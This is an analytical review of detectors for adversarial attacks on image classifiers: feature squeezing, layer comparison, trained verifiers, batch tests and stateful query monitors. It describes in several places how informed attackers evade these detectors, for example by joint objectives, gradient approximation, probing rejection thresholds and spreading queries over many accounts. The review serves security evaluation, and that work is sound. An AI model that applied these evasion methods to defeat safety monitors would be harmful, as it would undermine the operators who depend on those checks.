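The experiment supports the idea that attacks produce unusual amplification somewhere in the network, but the detector depends little on the concentration that gives the paper its title. When Yun and colleagues removed the concentration factor from the recovery test, its average AUC fell by 0.010, compared with 0.100 when they removed the size of the errors. So the recovery test relies mostly on how large the reconstruction errors are, and much less on whether they fall in a few layers.

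### High AUCs and the attacks that remain

On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer classifier, the fused score reached an AUC of 0.9985 against FGSM and 0.9999 against AutoAttack. Its AUC against Square, a black-box attack that changes random square regions, was 0.960. Several older detectors were close to guessing on AutoAttack, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the fused score reached 0.976 against FGSM and 0.9999 against PGD. It did worse against C&W, an optimisation attack named after Carlini and Wagner, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.955 for a rival detector called BEYOND.

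Results at a fixed threshold are more useful to an operator. The table below gives them for a false-positive rate of 5% and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column is derived from the accuracy that Yun and colleagues report with and without the detector.

| Attack | Accuracy without detector | Attacked images flagged | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.8% | 84.8% | 12.4% |
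| PGD | 0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| C&W | 47.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 88.9% | 11.1% |

The AutoAttack row is inconsistent with the AUC of 0.9999. Even at a 50% false-positive rate, the detector catches only 93.9% of AutoAttack images, and the detection rates in that row limit the AUC to about 0.962 at most. The two results therefore can't describe the same detector on the same images, even though both are for the same kind of classifier, data set and budget. An engineer would do better to plan with the 11.1% figure.

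Unlike the invented detector in the earlier table of hits and misses, this one catches successful FGSM attacks slightly more often than failed ones, so its bypass rate is lower than its overall miss rate of 15.2%. But its detection rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. In a separate FGSM run by the same team, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced the share of attacked images flagged from 86.8% to 57.7%.

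The detector also works less well on some newer network designs. Yun and colleagues adapted it to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to each other. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.882 against FGSM and 0.845 against PGD, but it was almost perfect against C&W.

In the main comparison, the detector added 2.59 million parameters, 1.49 times as many as the classifier it protected. BEYOND, which relies on a large external network, added 11.91 times as many. Much smaller recovery networks did almost as well on CIFAR-100 under PGD, where a version with 0.24 times the classifier's parameters lost less than 0.003 of AUC. The detector also adds computation, because each transformation in the logit test needs another run of the classifier. One transformation worked about as well as four, so the minimum is roughly one extra run per image, the same as for feature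 squeezing.

### Judging the picture alone

A detector can avoid that extra run by not using the classifier it protects. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers, which a small conventional classifier uses to label the image "clean" or "attacked". Nine of the numbers describe how the image's detail divides between coarse and fine patterns. Another 39 describe the strength and direction of local brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal ones.

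The models that take these 51 numbers as input have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters. One is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which has about 5,400 parameters. Computing the numbers also takes some time, but much less than running a large classifier again.

Unlike Yun and colleagues, Yang and colleagues trained their detector on attacked images. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85% when the training and test attacks were of the same type, but fell as low as 86.2% when they differed. The lowest result was for the small neural network trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

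The AUC in that worst case was 0.992, so the detector still ranked nearly all attacked images above nearly all clean ones. Accuracy was only 86.2%, so the threshold must have been in the wrong place for the new attack. A new threshold could fix this, but an operator who hasn't seen the attack doesn't know where to set it.

These accuracies also only loosely limit the false-positive rate. Half of the images in each matched test were attacks, so an accuracy of 97.8% is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0 to 4.4%. At a rate near the upper end, false alarms would outnumber detected attacks in a system where attacks are rare.

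Yang and colleagues offer a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the features can tell them apart. The proof uses the difference between the features of one clean image and its attacked version as the weights. This works for any two points that differ, but a detector needs one set of weights that separates all clean images from all attacked ones, and the proof doesn't show that such a set exists. The evidence for FeatureLens is therefore its test scores, which vary with the size of the attack. On images built to make a vision-language model ignore its safety training, accuracy was 98.2% with unlimited changes and 86.8% with a budget of 16/255.

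A more elaborate detector doesn't necessarily score higher. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines a network that recognises types of attack, several randomly altered copies of each image, and a final classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty. The main classifier has to run separately on every copy. The detector's AUC was 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This test was probably harder than the others because it included patches, geometric distortions and changes of texture or context as well as FGSM and PGD. Scores close to 1 mostly come from tests with small pixel changes spread across the image.

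### Setting the threshold with clean images

Yun and colleagues set the threshold by a rule that works for any suspicion score and needs only clean images. Collect $n$ clean images that played no part in building the detector, sort their scores from smallest to largest, choose a tolerable false-positive rate $\alpha$, and use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

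The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest clean score.

The reason this works is simple counting. The 999 scores leave 1,000 positions where the score of a new clean image could fall: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, every position is equally likely. Ten of them lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. (Ties can only lower it.)

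Under this rule, a stricter threshold needs more clean images. A 1% rate needs at least 99, because with fewer, $k$ would be larger than $n$ and the detector would never flag anything. A rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. With 999 images, the threshold's true rate would typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Yun and colleagues aimed for 5% with 5,000 calibration images and measured 5.58% on another 5,000. With 100 calibration images, one attempt in twenty gave a rate above 8.3%.

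Statisticians call the condition on the images exchangeability. It holds if every ordering of the calibration images and future clean images is equally likely, and it fails if the clean images change after calibration. When Yun and colleagues kept the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, they flagged 5.2% of brightened images, 6.5% of blurred images, 35.0% of images with random noise and 78.8% of pixelated images. Resetting the threshold with clean images of each changed type returned the false alarm rate to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

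Recalibrating to a higher threshold lets more attacks through. In a related experiment with a simplified score, Yun and colleagues calibrated on cropped images alone and caught 96.1% of attacks, but flagged 22.3% of noisy images that had not been attacked. Calibrating on a mixture of crops, mirror images and noise cut those false alarms to 4.8% but also lowered detection to 88.4%.

The rule doesn't use any attacks, so it doesn't measure how many a detector misses. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the rule by flagging 1% of clean images, but it would also flag only 1% of attacks.

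The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that maximises the product of accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones, because overall accuracy can't fall below that product. In their FGSM test, the product is highest at a false-positive rate of 10%. But overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it also can't fall below the smaller one, which is a tighter bound. Maximising the smaller accuracy instead gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

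By the same figures, the detector lowers overall accuracy if attacks are rare enough. If FGSM attacks made up 1% of images, the undefended classifier would be right 91.8% of the time, and the version with a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would be right 91.6% of the time. The detector improves accuracy only when attacks exceed about 1.6% of images. But this calculation treats rejecting a clean image as being as bad as giving a wrong answer, and few operators would agree where a wrong answer can cause a crash.

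### A detection claim for small devices

Cameras and sensors with little computing power often run networks made of depthwise-separable layers, which reduce computation by filtering each channel of the image separately before mixing the channels. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simple filters protect such networks. The study used 500 Tiny ImageNet images, one conventional network (ResNet50) and two depthwise-separable ones (MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0). The six defences were blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, reducing the number of brightness levels, shrinking and re-enlarging, and blurring followed by JPEG compression. The only attack was FGSM.

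The filters were poor at restoring the true labels of attacked images. At the smallest attack size, the best one restored the true label for 52.2% of images on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. Mukta and colleagues argue that the failure on EfficientNetB0 makes attacks easy to detect, because the filters disturb the network's output on clean images but leave its output on attacked images nearly unchanged. Their evidence compares the accuracy lost on clean images with the share of attacked images whose true label was restored. Over the 14 filter settings in their table, the loss averages 23.1 percentage points and the share restored averages about 0.2% (they give 24.1 for the average gap).

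But a filter can change the output without recovering the true label. If an attack turns "stop" into "speed limit 80", for example, blurring may then turn that into "speed limit 60", which is a large change in output but not a recovery. Even with a recovery rate of 0%, the filter could have changed the label of every attacked image. To support their claim, Mukta and colleagues would need to report the change in output, the $\delta$ of feature squeezing, for clean and attacked images. They define $\delta$ but give no values for it.

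Their proposed rule also contradicts their own argument. It flags an image when $\delta$ is large, but if filters changed clean outputs a lot and attacked outputs very little, as they argue, the rule would reject clean images and accept attacks.

Reversing the rule wouldn't fix a detector that looks only at labels. The largest gap in their table comes from a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a 5-by-5 square. EfficientNetB0 classified all 500 clean images correctly before filtering but only 55.2% afterward, so the filter changed the label of 44.8%. A detector that flags changed labels would therefore reject 44.8% of clean images. One that flags unchanged labels would reject 55.2%, even if it caught every attack. The full softmax values might separate clean images from attacks better than labels do, but showing that would take an ROC analysis, which is based on the same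 curve as the AUC. Mukta and colleagues leave that analysis and the choice of a threshold to future work.

There are also doubts about the EfficientNetB0 data. The standard measure of how closely an attacked image matches the original was 4.56 decibels for this network at every attack size, while for the other two networks it was about 51 decibels at the smallest size. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude those values from their image-quality comparison, but the detection claim depends on the same network. An error in the quality measure alone would not affect that claim, but if the network received wrongly scaled pixels, its recovery results need checking too. The attack in this part of the study was also tiny, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the image could erase or distort it.

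The paper's conclusion puts the overhead at under a millisecond, which accounts for the filter (0.02 to 0.74 milliseconds per image) but not for the second run of the network needed to compare outputs. Mukta and colleagues acknowledge this second run elsewhere in the paper. On their processor, one run took 390 milliseconds for MobileNetV2, about 404 for EfficientNetB0 and 844 for ResNet50. At those speeds, a device running EfficientNetB0 would go from about 2.5 images a second to 1.2.

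Yun and colleagues have better evidence on whether attacks on depthwise-separable networks are easier to detect. Their logit test, which also compares outputs before and after a transformation, had an average AUC of 0.983 on a conventional network, but 0.940 on ShuffleNetV2 and 0.913 on MobileNetV2. Their transformations and data set were different, so these results don't refute the claim that attacks on such networks are easier to detect, but they make it less plausible. The recovery test averaged 0.994 on MobileNetV2, so detection can still work well on small networks.

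### When compression looks like an attack

Clean images in benchmarks tend to be more uniform than those a deployed system receives, many of which have been JPEG-compressed one or more times. JPEG divides an image into small blocks and rounds off the fine detail in each, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Like an attack, this changes many pixels by small amounts in a structured pattern.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried to flag attacked images in a competition on deepfakes, or fabricated faces. They cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers changed, which gave 24 numbers per image. A model trained on these numbers separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.981 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked fakes.

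Kim and colleagues then ran it on the competition's test images. These came with no record of earlier compression, so the team estimated the JPEG quality from the visible edges between blocks.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
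| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Over all 6,002 images this comes to about 27%. Even the best-preserved images triggered false alarms more than ten times as often as the unattacked fakes in the first test. The detector had learned to recognise something that attacks and compression have in common.

Another of the team's detectors failed more abruptly. It measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of normal images, and it separated attacked images from normal ones perfectly in a trial with 100 of each. On the full test set, it detected none of the 1,002 attacked images that the team had submitted itself. Typical distances there were almost seven times as large as in the trial, so the decision rule from the trial no longer worked.

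Kim and colleagues got better results with a method closely related to feature squeezing. They applied a small median filter to images and measured the change in a deepfake classifier's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. In one classifier, the filter moved the raw score by 31 points on average for attacked images and by 0.85 for real ones. Converting the scores to probabilities and back reduced the 31 to 0.30, because the computer had rounded probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. A feature-squeezing detector that compares probabilities can lose part of its signal in the same way.

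With the best of six classifiers, this method reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.98 on uncompressed images from four sources. After JPEG compression at quality 80, the AUCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. At quality 70, the AUC for face swaps was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. No tested combination of filters gave a usable result at that quality or below.

Recalibrating the detector's threshold can bring the false-positive rate back to the chosen level after compression, but it can't restore the ability to detect attacks if compression has removed the difference between clean and attacked images. A car maker that controls its cameras can recalibrate with clean images compressed exactly as the car compresses them. A website that accepts photographs from anyone would need to estimate how each one had been compressed.

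## Tests against attackers who know the detector

The benchmark attacks were designed only to make the classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the detector also has to keep the suspicion score below the threshold. Knowing about the detector helps the attacker because a fixed attack usually raises the wrong label's score much higher than it needs to. In the stop-sign example, the altered frame scored 0.94 for "speed limit 80" and 0.81 for suspicion, with the threshold at 0.60. An image that scored only 0.55 for "speed limit 80" and 0.58 for suspicion would still change the label, and the car would accept it. There may be many such images within the perturbation budget, but a search that ignores the detector is not designed to stop at one.

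An attacker who knows the detector needs an image that the classifier mislabels and that gets a low suspicion score. How much harder the second condition makes the attack depends on how much it conflicts with the first. If the detector flags images on which the classifier is unsure, the conditions don't conflict, because making the classifier more confident in the wrong label also lowers the suspicion score. If a detector could flag every mislabeled image, no image would meet both conditions. Real detectors fall between these extremes, but a fixed attack can't show where, because it doesn't try to lower the suspicion score.

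### Ten detectors, then thirteen defences

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which NIST cites on bypassing detection methods, set the pattern for later tests. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, and so uses a fixed attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developers trained the detector but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data, so they train a substitute and attack that.

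Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a stronger method than the original tests had. All ten failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

Developers trained two of the detectors on attacked images, one as an extra "adversarial" class inside the classifier and the other as a separate network. On handwritten digits, the first caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks and the second caught 98%. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the separate detector as a single network with eleven outputs, ten digits and "adversarial", so that any image labelled as a digit had also passed the detector. Informed attacks succeeded every time against both designs. The average L2 change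 rose from 2.05 with no detector to 2.26 for the first and 2.31 for the second, an increase of only 10 to 13%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way of combining the attacker's two aims often made a detector look far more robust than it was, because the search got stuck even though evasive images existed. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the testers can show that the attack was working.

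Three years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The developers of these defences had tried to run adaptive attacks themselves, but their attacks were too weak, often because they were complicated or aimed at the wrong part of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues worked out what each defence relied on and designed a separate attack for it, generally preferring simple attacks.

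These re-evaluations and related work led to a set of rules for testing a detector:

- Attack the classifier, the detector and any preprocessing together, through the score the detector really uses. Images made to evade one detector are poor evidence about another.
- Use an objective whose improvement brings the attacker closer to success, and try more than one. If it weighs the two aims against each other, vary the weight until the attack gets weaker on both sides of the best value.
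- If some step in the defence blocks gradients, substitute a smooth approximation when computing them, and also try attacks that need no gradients.
- Report how many images fooled the classifier, confirm that every change stayed within the budget, and check that a larger budget gives more successes.

The 2020 results are also a reason to be cautious about any developer's own adaptive test. The bypass rate it measures is a lower bound, since someone else may find a better attack.

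### A verifier trained against its own attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, followed most of these rules and also trained their detector on attacks aimed at it. Their system has two networks of the same design. They trained the classifier in the ordinary way and then left it fixed. The second network, the verifier, began as a copy of the classifier and received further training. In use, both networks process the image. The classifier picks a label $\hat y$, and the suspicion score is one minus the probability $g_{\hat y}(x)$ that the verifier gives to that label:

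$$A(x) = 1 - g_{\hat y}(x)$$

If the classifier picks "speed limit 80" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.04, the score is 0.96. Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of the clean images with that label score above it.

For each training image with true label $y$, they chose a wrong label $r$ and searched within 8/255 for an altered image $u$ that minimised

$$\ell(f(u), r) \;-\; \ell(g(u), y) \;+\; 0.05\,G(u, r)$$

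Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the verifier, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when a network gives the stated label a high probability. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the right one. The third term, $G$, uses patterns in the classifier's late layers that are typical of clean images of each class, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. It is small when the altered image produces a pattern like that of clean images of class $r$. The verifier learned to give the true label to images altered by seven PGD steps. Further training terms kept it accurate on clean images and kept its outputs on them close to the classifier's.

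The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs), with three random seeds each. In each run, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 altered images that made the classifier give a chosen wrong label, 100 for each label, and checked that all were within the budget. The attacker had full knowledge of both networks and took 80 steps, compared with seven in training.

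They also tested four detectors that need little computation, attacking each through its own score. The first uses the classifier's highest softmax value. The second, energy, combines all the class scores. The third, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the classifier's internal features lie from those typical of a class. The fourth is a small logistic model trained on the activations. The table gives the bypass rates at a false-positive rate of about 5%. All rows except the last are for PGD attacks with the 8/255 limit.

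| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic model on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the four detectors that need little compute had AUCs between 0.006 and 0.030, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because attacked images nearly always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. If the detectors also flagged images that look too normal, an attacker who knew about that rule could aim for the middle of the clean range instead.

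The verifier did much better against L∞ attacks, but still accepted more than half of the images that fooled the classifier. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Two other L∞ attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training gave bypass rates within 0.3 percentage points of PGD's on that data set. That is encouraging, but one finishes with PGD steps and both follow gradients, so all three attacks could miss the same evasive images.

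Many real attackers would probably succeed more than 57% of the time. Each attack in the test had to produce one particular wrong label, but someone who only wants a car to miss a stop sign can try every wrong label and keep any image that gets past the verifier.

### Where the verifier's protection comes from

Vashagh and Razavi-Far then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the training on adaptive attacks, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010, and its bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Without that training, the verifier is a copy of the classifier trained only to keep matching it on clean images, so an attack that fools one network tends to fool the other. Using a separate network gave almost no protection by itself, which counts against the claim by Chattopadhyay and colleagues that a detector's independence protects it.

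The activation signatures, which the paper's subtitle emphasises, made detection slightly worse. A version trained without them had a bypass rate of 51.1% on CIFAR-10, about six percentage points lower than the version with them, and a higher AUC. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images.

So most of the protection comes from adversarial training. To get a wrong label past the verifier, an attacker must also make an adversarially trained network accept that label. This puts the attacker's two conditions in conflict, which detectors that need little computation fail to do. The verifier's figures resemble those of an adversarially trained classifier. It classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and flagged about 43% of successful attacks at the 8/255 limit. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues got 87.3% of clean images right, and 45.8% under attack at the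 same limit. The networks and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the similarity is roughly what one would expect if detecting attacks were about as hard as classifying them correctly, a relationship that theorists have partly proved.

Pairing the verifier with the original classifier works somewhat better on clean images than using the verifier alone as the classifier. The original classifier was right on 93.4% of clean images and the verifier rejected 5.6%, so even if the classifier was right on every rejected image, the pair still accepted a correct answer for 87.9%. The operator can also leave the deployed classifier untouched. However, the pair requires running a second network of the same size and adversarial training with many PGD steps, which together account for much of the computation that a light detector was supposed to avoid.

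The false-positive limit also weakens the verifier. On the same clean images, the verifier's accuracy was 7.7 percentage points below the classifier's, so the two networks must have preferred different labels on at least that share. The system rejected only 5.6%, so its thresholds let some disagreements through. An attacker can therefore pass by raising the verifier's probability for the wrong label just enough, even if the verifier still prefers the right one.

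The L2 results show another limit of training on one kind of attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, nearly all L2 attacks got past the verifier, which flagged them about as often as clean images at the chosen thresholds (4.4% versus 5.6% on CIFAR-10, and 5.5% versus 5.1% on SVHN). Vashagh and Razavi-Far present this as a limitation across perturbation types, but the size of the attack budget may also matter. An image in either data set has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. The L2 attack was allowed a distance of 3.0, more than any image could have moved in the verifier's adversarial training.

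The same arithmetic might explain why the STL-10 results were so different. Its photographs are 96 pixels on a side, and at that size the 8/255 limit allows an L2 distance of up to 5.2, so an L2 limit of 3.0 would be tighter. The verifier took about four times as long per image on STL-10, which suggests it processed larger pictures. A test with L2 budgets matched to the image size would show how much of the failure comes from the norm and how much from the larger change, though attackers can use a norm the developer didn't train on whatever the result.

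### The layer-comparison detector under informed attack

The detector that checks a classifier's layers against each other needs no adversarial training. Its designers also attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, using the same CIFAR-10 classifier and 8/255 limit as in their fixed tests. They used the general adaptive-attack objective, with the detector's fused score as the suspicion score and $\lambda$ as its weight. The detector ranks each score against those of clean images, and this ranking gives no useful gradient, so they used a smooth approximation of it, as the rules recommend.

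At a 5% false-positive rate, 76.6% to 79.3% of the images that the classifier had originally got right were misclassified after the attack and accepted by the detector. In the fixed PGD test, the detector accepted wrong answers on 0.7% of images. The detector's score already counts unusually low values as suspicious, so this result also shows that flagging images that look too normal doesn't stop an informed attacker.

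Raising the threshold for what counts as safe didn't help much either. With a quarter of clean images rejected, 46 to 56% of the attacks still succeeded, and with half rejected, 25 to 31% did. Two older detectors, BEYOND and one by Mao and colleagues, did worse. About 81% of attacks on them succeeded with a quarter of clean images rejected.

The designers tried three values of the weight $\lambda$ (0.25, 0.5 and 1), and the attack was strongest at 1 for every false-positive rate. The differences are within the noise at a 5% false-positive rate but clear at 50%. A value above 1, which they did not try, might have done better, so the success rates are best read as lower bounds.

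They also used Orthogonal PGD, an attack that doesn't require choosing a weight, which Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues introduced in 2021. It moves the image in directions that serve one aim without, to a first approximation, undoing progress on the other. At the 5% false-positive rate, it succeeded on 66.3% of images against the layer-comparison detector and 86.2% against BEYOND. Four older detectors stopped none of these attacks. Against the layer-comparison detector, Orthogonal PGD was about 13 percentage points weaker than the best weighted attack, so a test that used only Orthogonal PGD would have overstated the detector's robustness.

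The detector offered some resistance because the attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and evading detection, conflict locally. For 1,000 successful fixed attacks, its designers compared the gradient direction that makes the classifier more wrong with the one that lowers the recovery score, the part based on reconstruction errors. The two directions opposed each other for 99.8% of the images, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). But an attacker who searches further from those images can usually find one that achieves both aims.

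The detector looks much stronger when paired with an adversarially trained classifier. In one test, at a 5% false-positive rate, the informed attack failed on 93% of images, counting it as a failure if the classifier was still right or the detector flagged the image. Another test with several such classifiers gave lower figures. The most robust of them classified 55.9% of attacked images correctly by itself, and adding the detector raised the share of failed attacks to 83.1%.

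In that second test, the detector was less likely to flag an attacked image if the classifier got it wrong. It flagged 73.0% of all attacked images, but the rise of 27.2 percentage points means that it flagged only 62% of the misclassified ones. If the detector and classifier had failed independently, 88.1% of images would have been safe. With two less robust classifiers, the detector was more likely to flag an attacked image if the classifier got it wrong.

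In a further test, 97.6% of images were safe after an attack that needs no gradients made 1,000 queries per image. The attack used only the classifier's outputs and never queried the detector, so it is a fixed attack. It can show whether the classifier has a weakness that gradient-based attacks miss because the gradients are useless, but it gives little information about an attacker who watches which images the system rejects.

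### Testing a batch instead of an image

Attacks might be easier to detect from several images than from one. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same source as a reference set of clean ones. It uses one statistic to compare how widely the classifier's internal features spread within each set, and another to compare how the features fluctuate when random noise is added to each image several times.

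To set a threshold, the method pools the batch with the reference images, reshuffles them many times into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the combined statistic for each reshuffle. If the batch is clean, its statistic should be similar to the reshuffled ones. The method flags a batch only when its statistic exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

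The method flagged every batch of ten images attacked with ordinary PGD at 4/255. Zhou and colleagues then ran a version of PGD that also minimised the statistic. The share flagged fell to 81.8% for batches of ten, but the method still flagged 99.8% of batches of 20 and all batches of 30 or more. Knowing the detector helped the attacker much less here than against the single-image detectors.

The ranking of the two statistics reversed under the informed attack, however. On batches of ten, the spread statistic flagged 100% under the fixed attack and the noise statistic flagged 48.6%. Under the informed attack, the spread statistic fell to 18.6%, while the noise statistic fell only to 38.8%. Choosing between them based on the fixed test would therefore have led to the weaker defense against an informed attacker.

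The combined result also depends on conditions that favour the defender. The perturbation limit was 4/255, half that used for the other two detectors, and every image in the adaptive test's batches was an attack. Zhou and colleagues tested batches that mixed attacks with clean images only for ordinary PGD. In those tests, the method flagged 35% of batches when 10 of 50 images were attacks and 90% when 20 were. An attacker who needs only one misread sign can easily keep the number of attack images below these levels.

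The informed results for the three detectors are hard to put on one scale, but side by side they show what each test demanded.

| Detector | L∞ limit | Attacker's goal | Missed in the informed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 8/255 | A chosen wrong label on one image | 57% of successful attacks |
| Layer comparison | 8/255 | Any wrong label on one image | 77–79% of images |
| USAD | 4/255 | A whole batch of attacked images | 18% of batches of 10, none of 50 |

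The attacker had a harder goal in the verifier's test than in the layer-comparison test, so the gap between 57% and 77–79% is partly due to that difference. USAD's miss rates can't substitute for either test's results, because Zhou and colleagues propose it as a monitor that triggers other defences, not as a replacement for a detector that judges single images.

The detector suits a website better than a car. A camera taking 30 frames a second fills 10,800 batches of ten in an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 540 false alarms an hour. The 5% limit also assumes that the clean images in a batch are like random draws from the reference set, but ten consecutive frames of one street are too similar to each other for that.

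### Watching the sequence of queries

Another kind of detector looks for signs that someone is developing an attack. An attacker who can only submit images and see the answers has to learn from many attempts. NIST reports that recent attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that still means hundreds of submissions, most of them slight variations on one picture, which ordinary users rarely send.

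*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a defence that looks for the similar images an attacker submits while searching for an adversarial one. The service stores each account's recent images in a compressed form that changes only slightly when the image does. It compares each new image with its nearest neighbours in the record, and if their average distance is too small, it treats the account as an attacker's and can close it. The method doesn't judge whether any single image is adversarial. Its advantage is that the attacker's need to search efficiently conflicts with the need to avoid detection, because small steps make the search efficient but also make it detectable.

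Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over more accounts, for example by sending ten queries from each of 100 accounts instead of 1,000 from one. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) counters this by comparing queries across all accounts. It reduces each image to a set of short codes computed from overlapping segments of its pixels, and rejects a new image that shares too many codes with an earlier one. Li and colleagues reported that it detected nearly all the attacks they tried, often within a few queries.

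A year later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that these defences also fail against an informed attacker. The attacker first uses the service's rejections to learn how similar two queries can be without being rejected, and then searches with queries that stay just far enough apart. This raised success rates against recent defences of this kind, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets, within a reasonable number of queries. A service that returned a plausible answer instead of openly rejecting a query might leak less information, but it would give false answers to some honest users.

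Checking query records also can't reveal an attacker who trains a surrogate model and searches for a working attack on that, because the attacker may need to send the service only one image. Cameras produce long runs of nearly identical frames in normal use, so the method suits a service that receives separate uploads much better than it suits a car or a security camera.

### Which secrets last

Defenders often reply that tests with full knowledge are unrealistic because hardly any real attacker has the detector's weights. This is partly right, since a detector that flags 99% of fixed attacks will stop people who download a standard attack and try it. Finding out what attackers do in practice also partly requires field studies. But the defenders' argument holds only while the relevant details of the detector stay secret, and some details stay secret longer than others.

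A detector's general method is the hardest part to keep secret, because developers publish papers and file patents, employees change jobs, and attackers can guess from a limited number of common designs. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the method but lacked the trained detector, and they report that their attacks broke the detectors in that setting too.

A detector's weights and thresholds stay secret only until someone extracts them, and an attacker can buy a car or camera that contains them. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips make extraction harder, but if a million cars run the same software, one successful extraction exposes them all. A manufacturer could give each car a slightly different detector. An attacker who owned one car would then be in roughly the limited-knowledge position when attacking the others, which is better for the defender but, judging by the 2017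 results, not safe.

Even if the weights stay locked, a car's owner can show it altered signs in a garage for months and watch whether it adopts the speed limit shown, slows down or switches to the map. The maker will have no record of these trials unless the car reports them. The detector's threshold may not stay secret for long either, because each accepted or rejected sign narrows the range in which it could lie.

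Software updates can force an attacker to start again, but only if they change the parts the attacker has studied. Retraining a detector for every new classifier takes a lot of work, so *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes keeping the detector's trained core when the classifier behind it changes, and training only the layers that connect the two. This saves work for the developer, but probably also for an attacker who has studied the old detector.

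Limits on access are more dependable when the model runs on the maker's own servers. As long as the servers are secure, outsiders can't read the weights, and the operator can limit the number of queries, charge for them or demand proof of identity. Attackers can still develop attacks on a surrogate model, but they can't practice cheaply and privately on the real system. An access gate has this protection if it sends its pictures to a guarded server, but not if it does all its processing in a device that anyone can buy.

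Even an attacker who buys the product can't predict random choices made separately for each image, such as which blur to apply before comparing outputs. These choices also protect less than they seem to, because an attacker can look for an image that works for most of them. Conditions the attacker can't control during the attack are more useful to the defender. Even someone who knows every weight in the system can't be certain of the exact angle, light and distance at which a camera will see a sticker.

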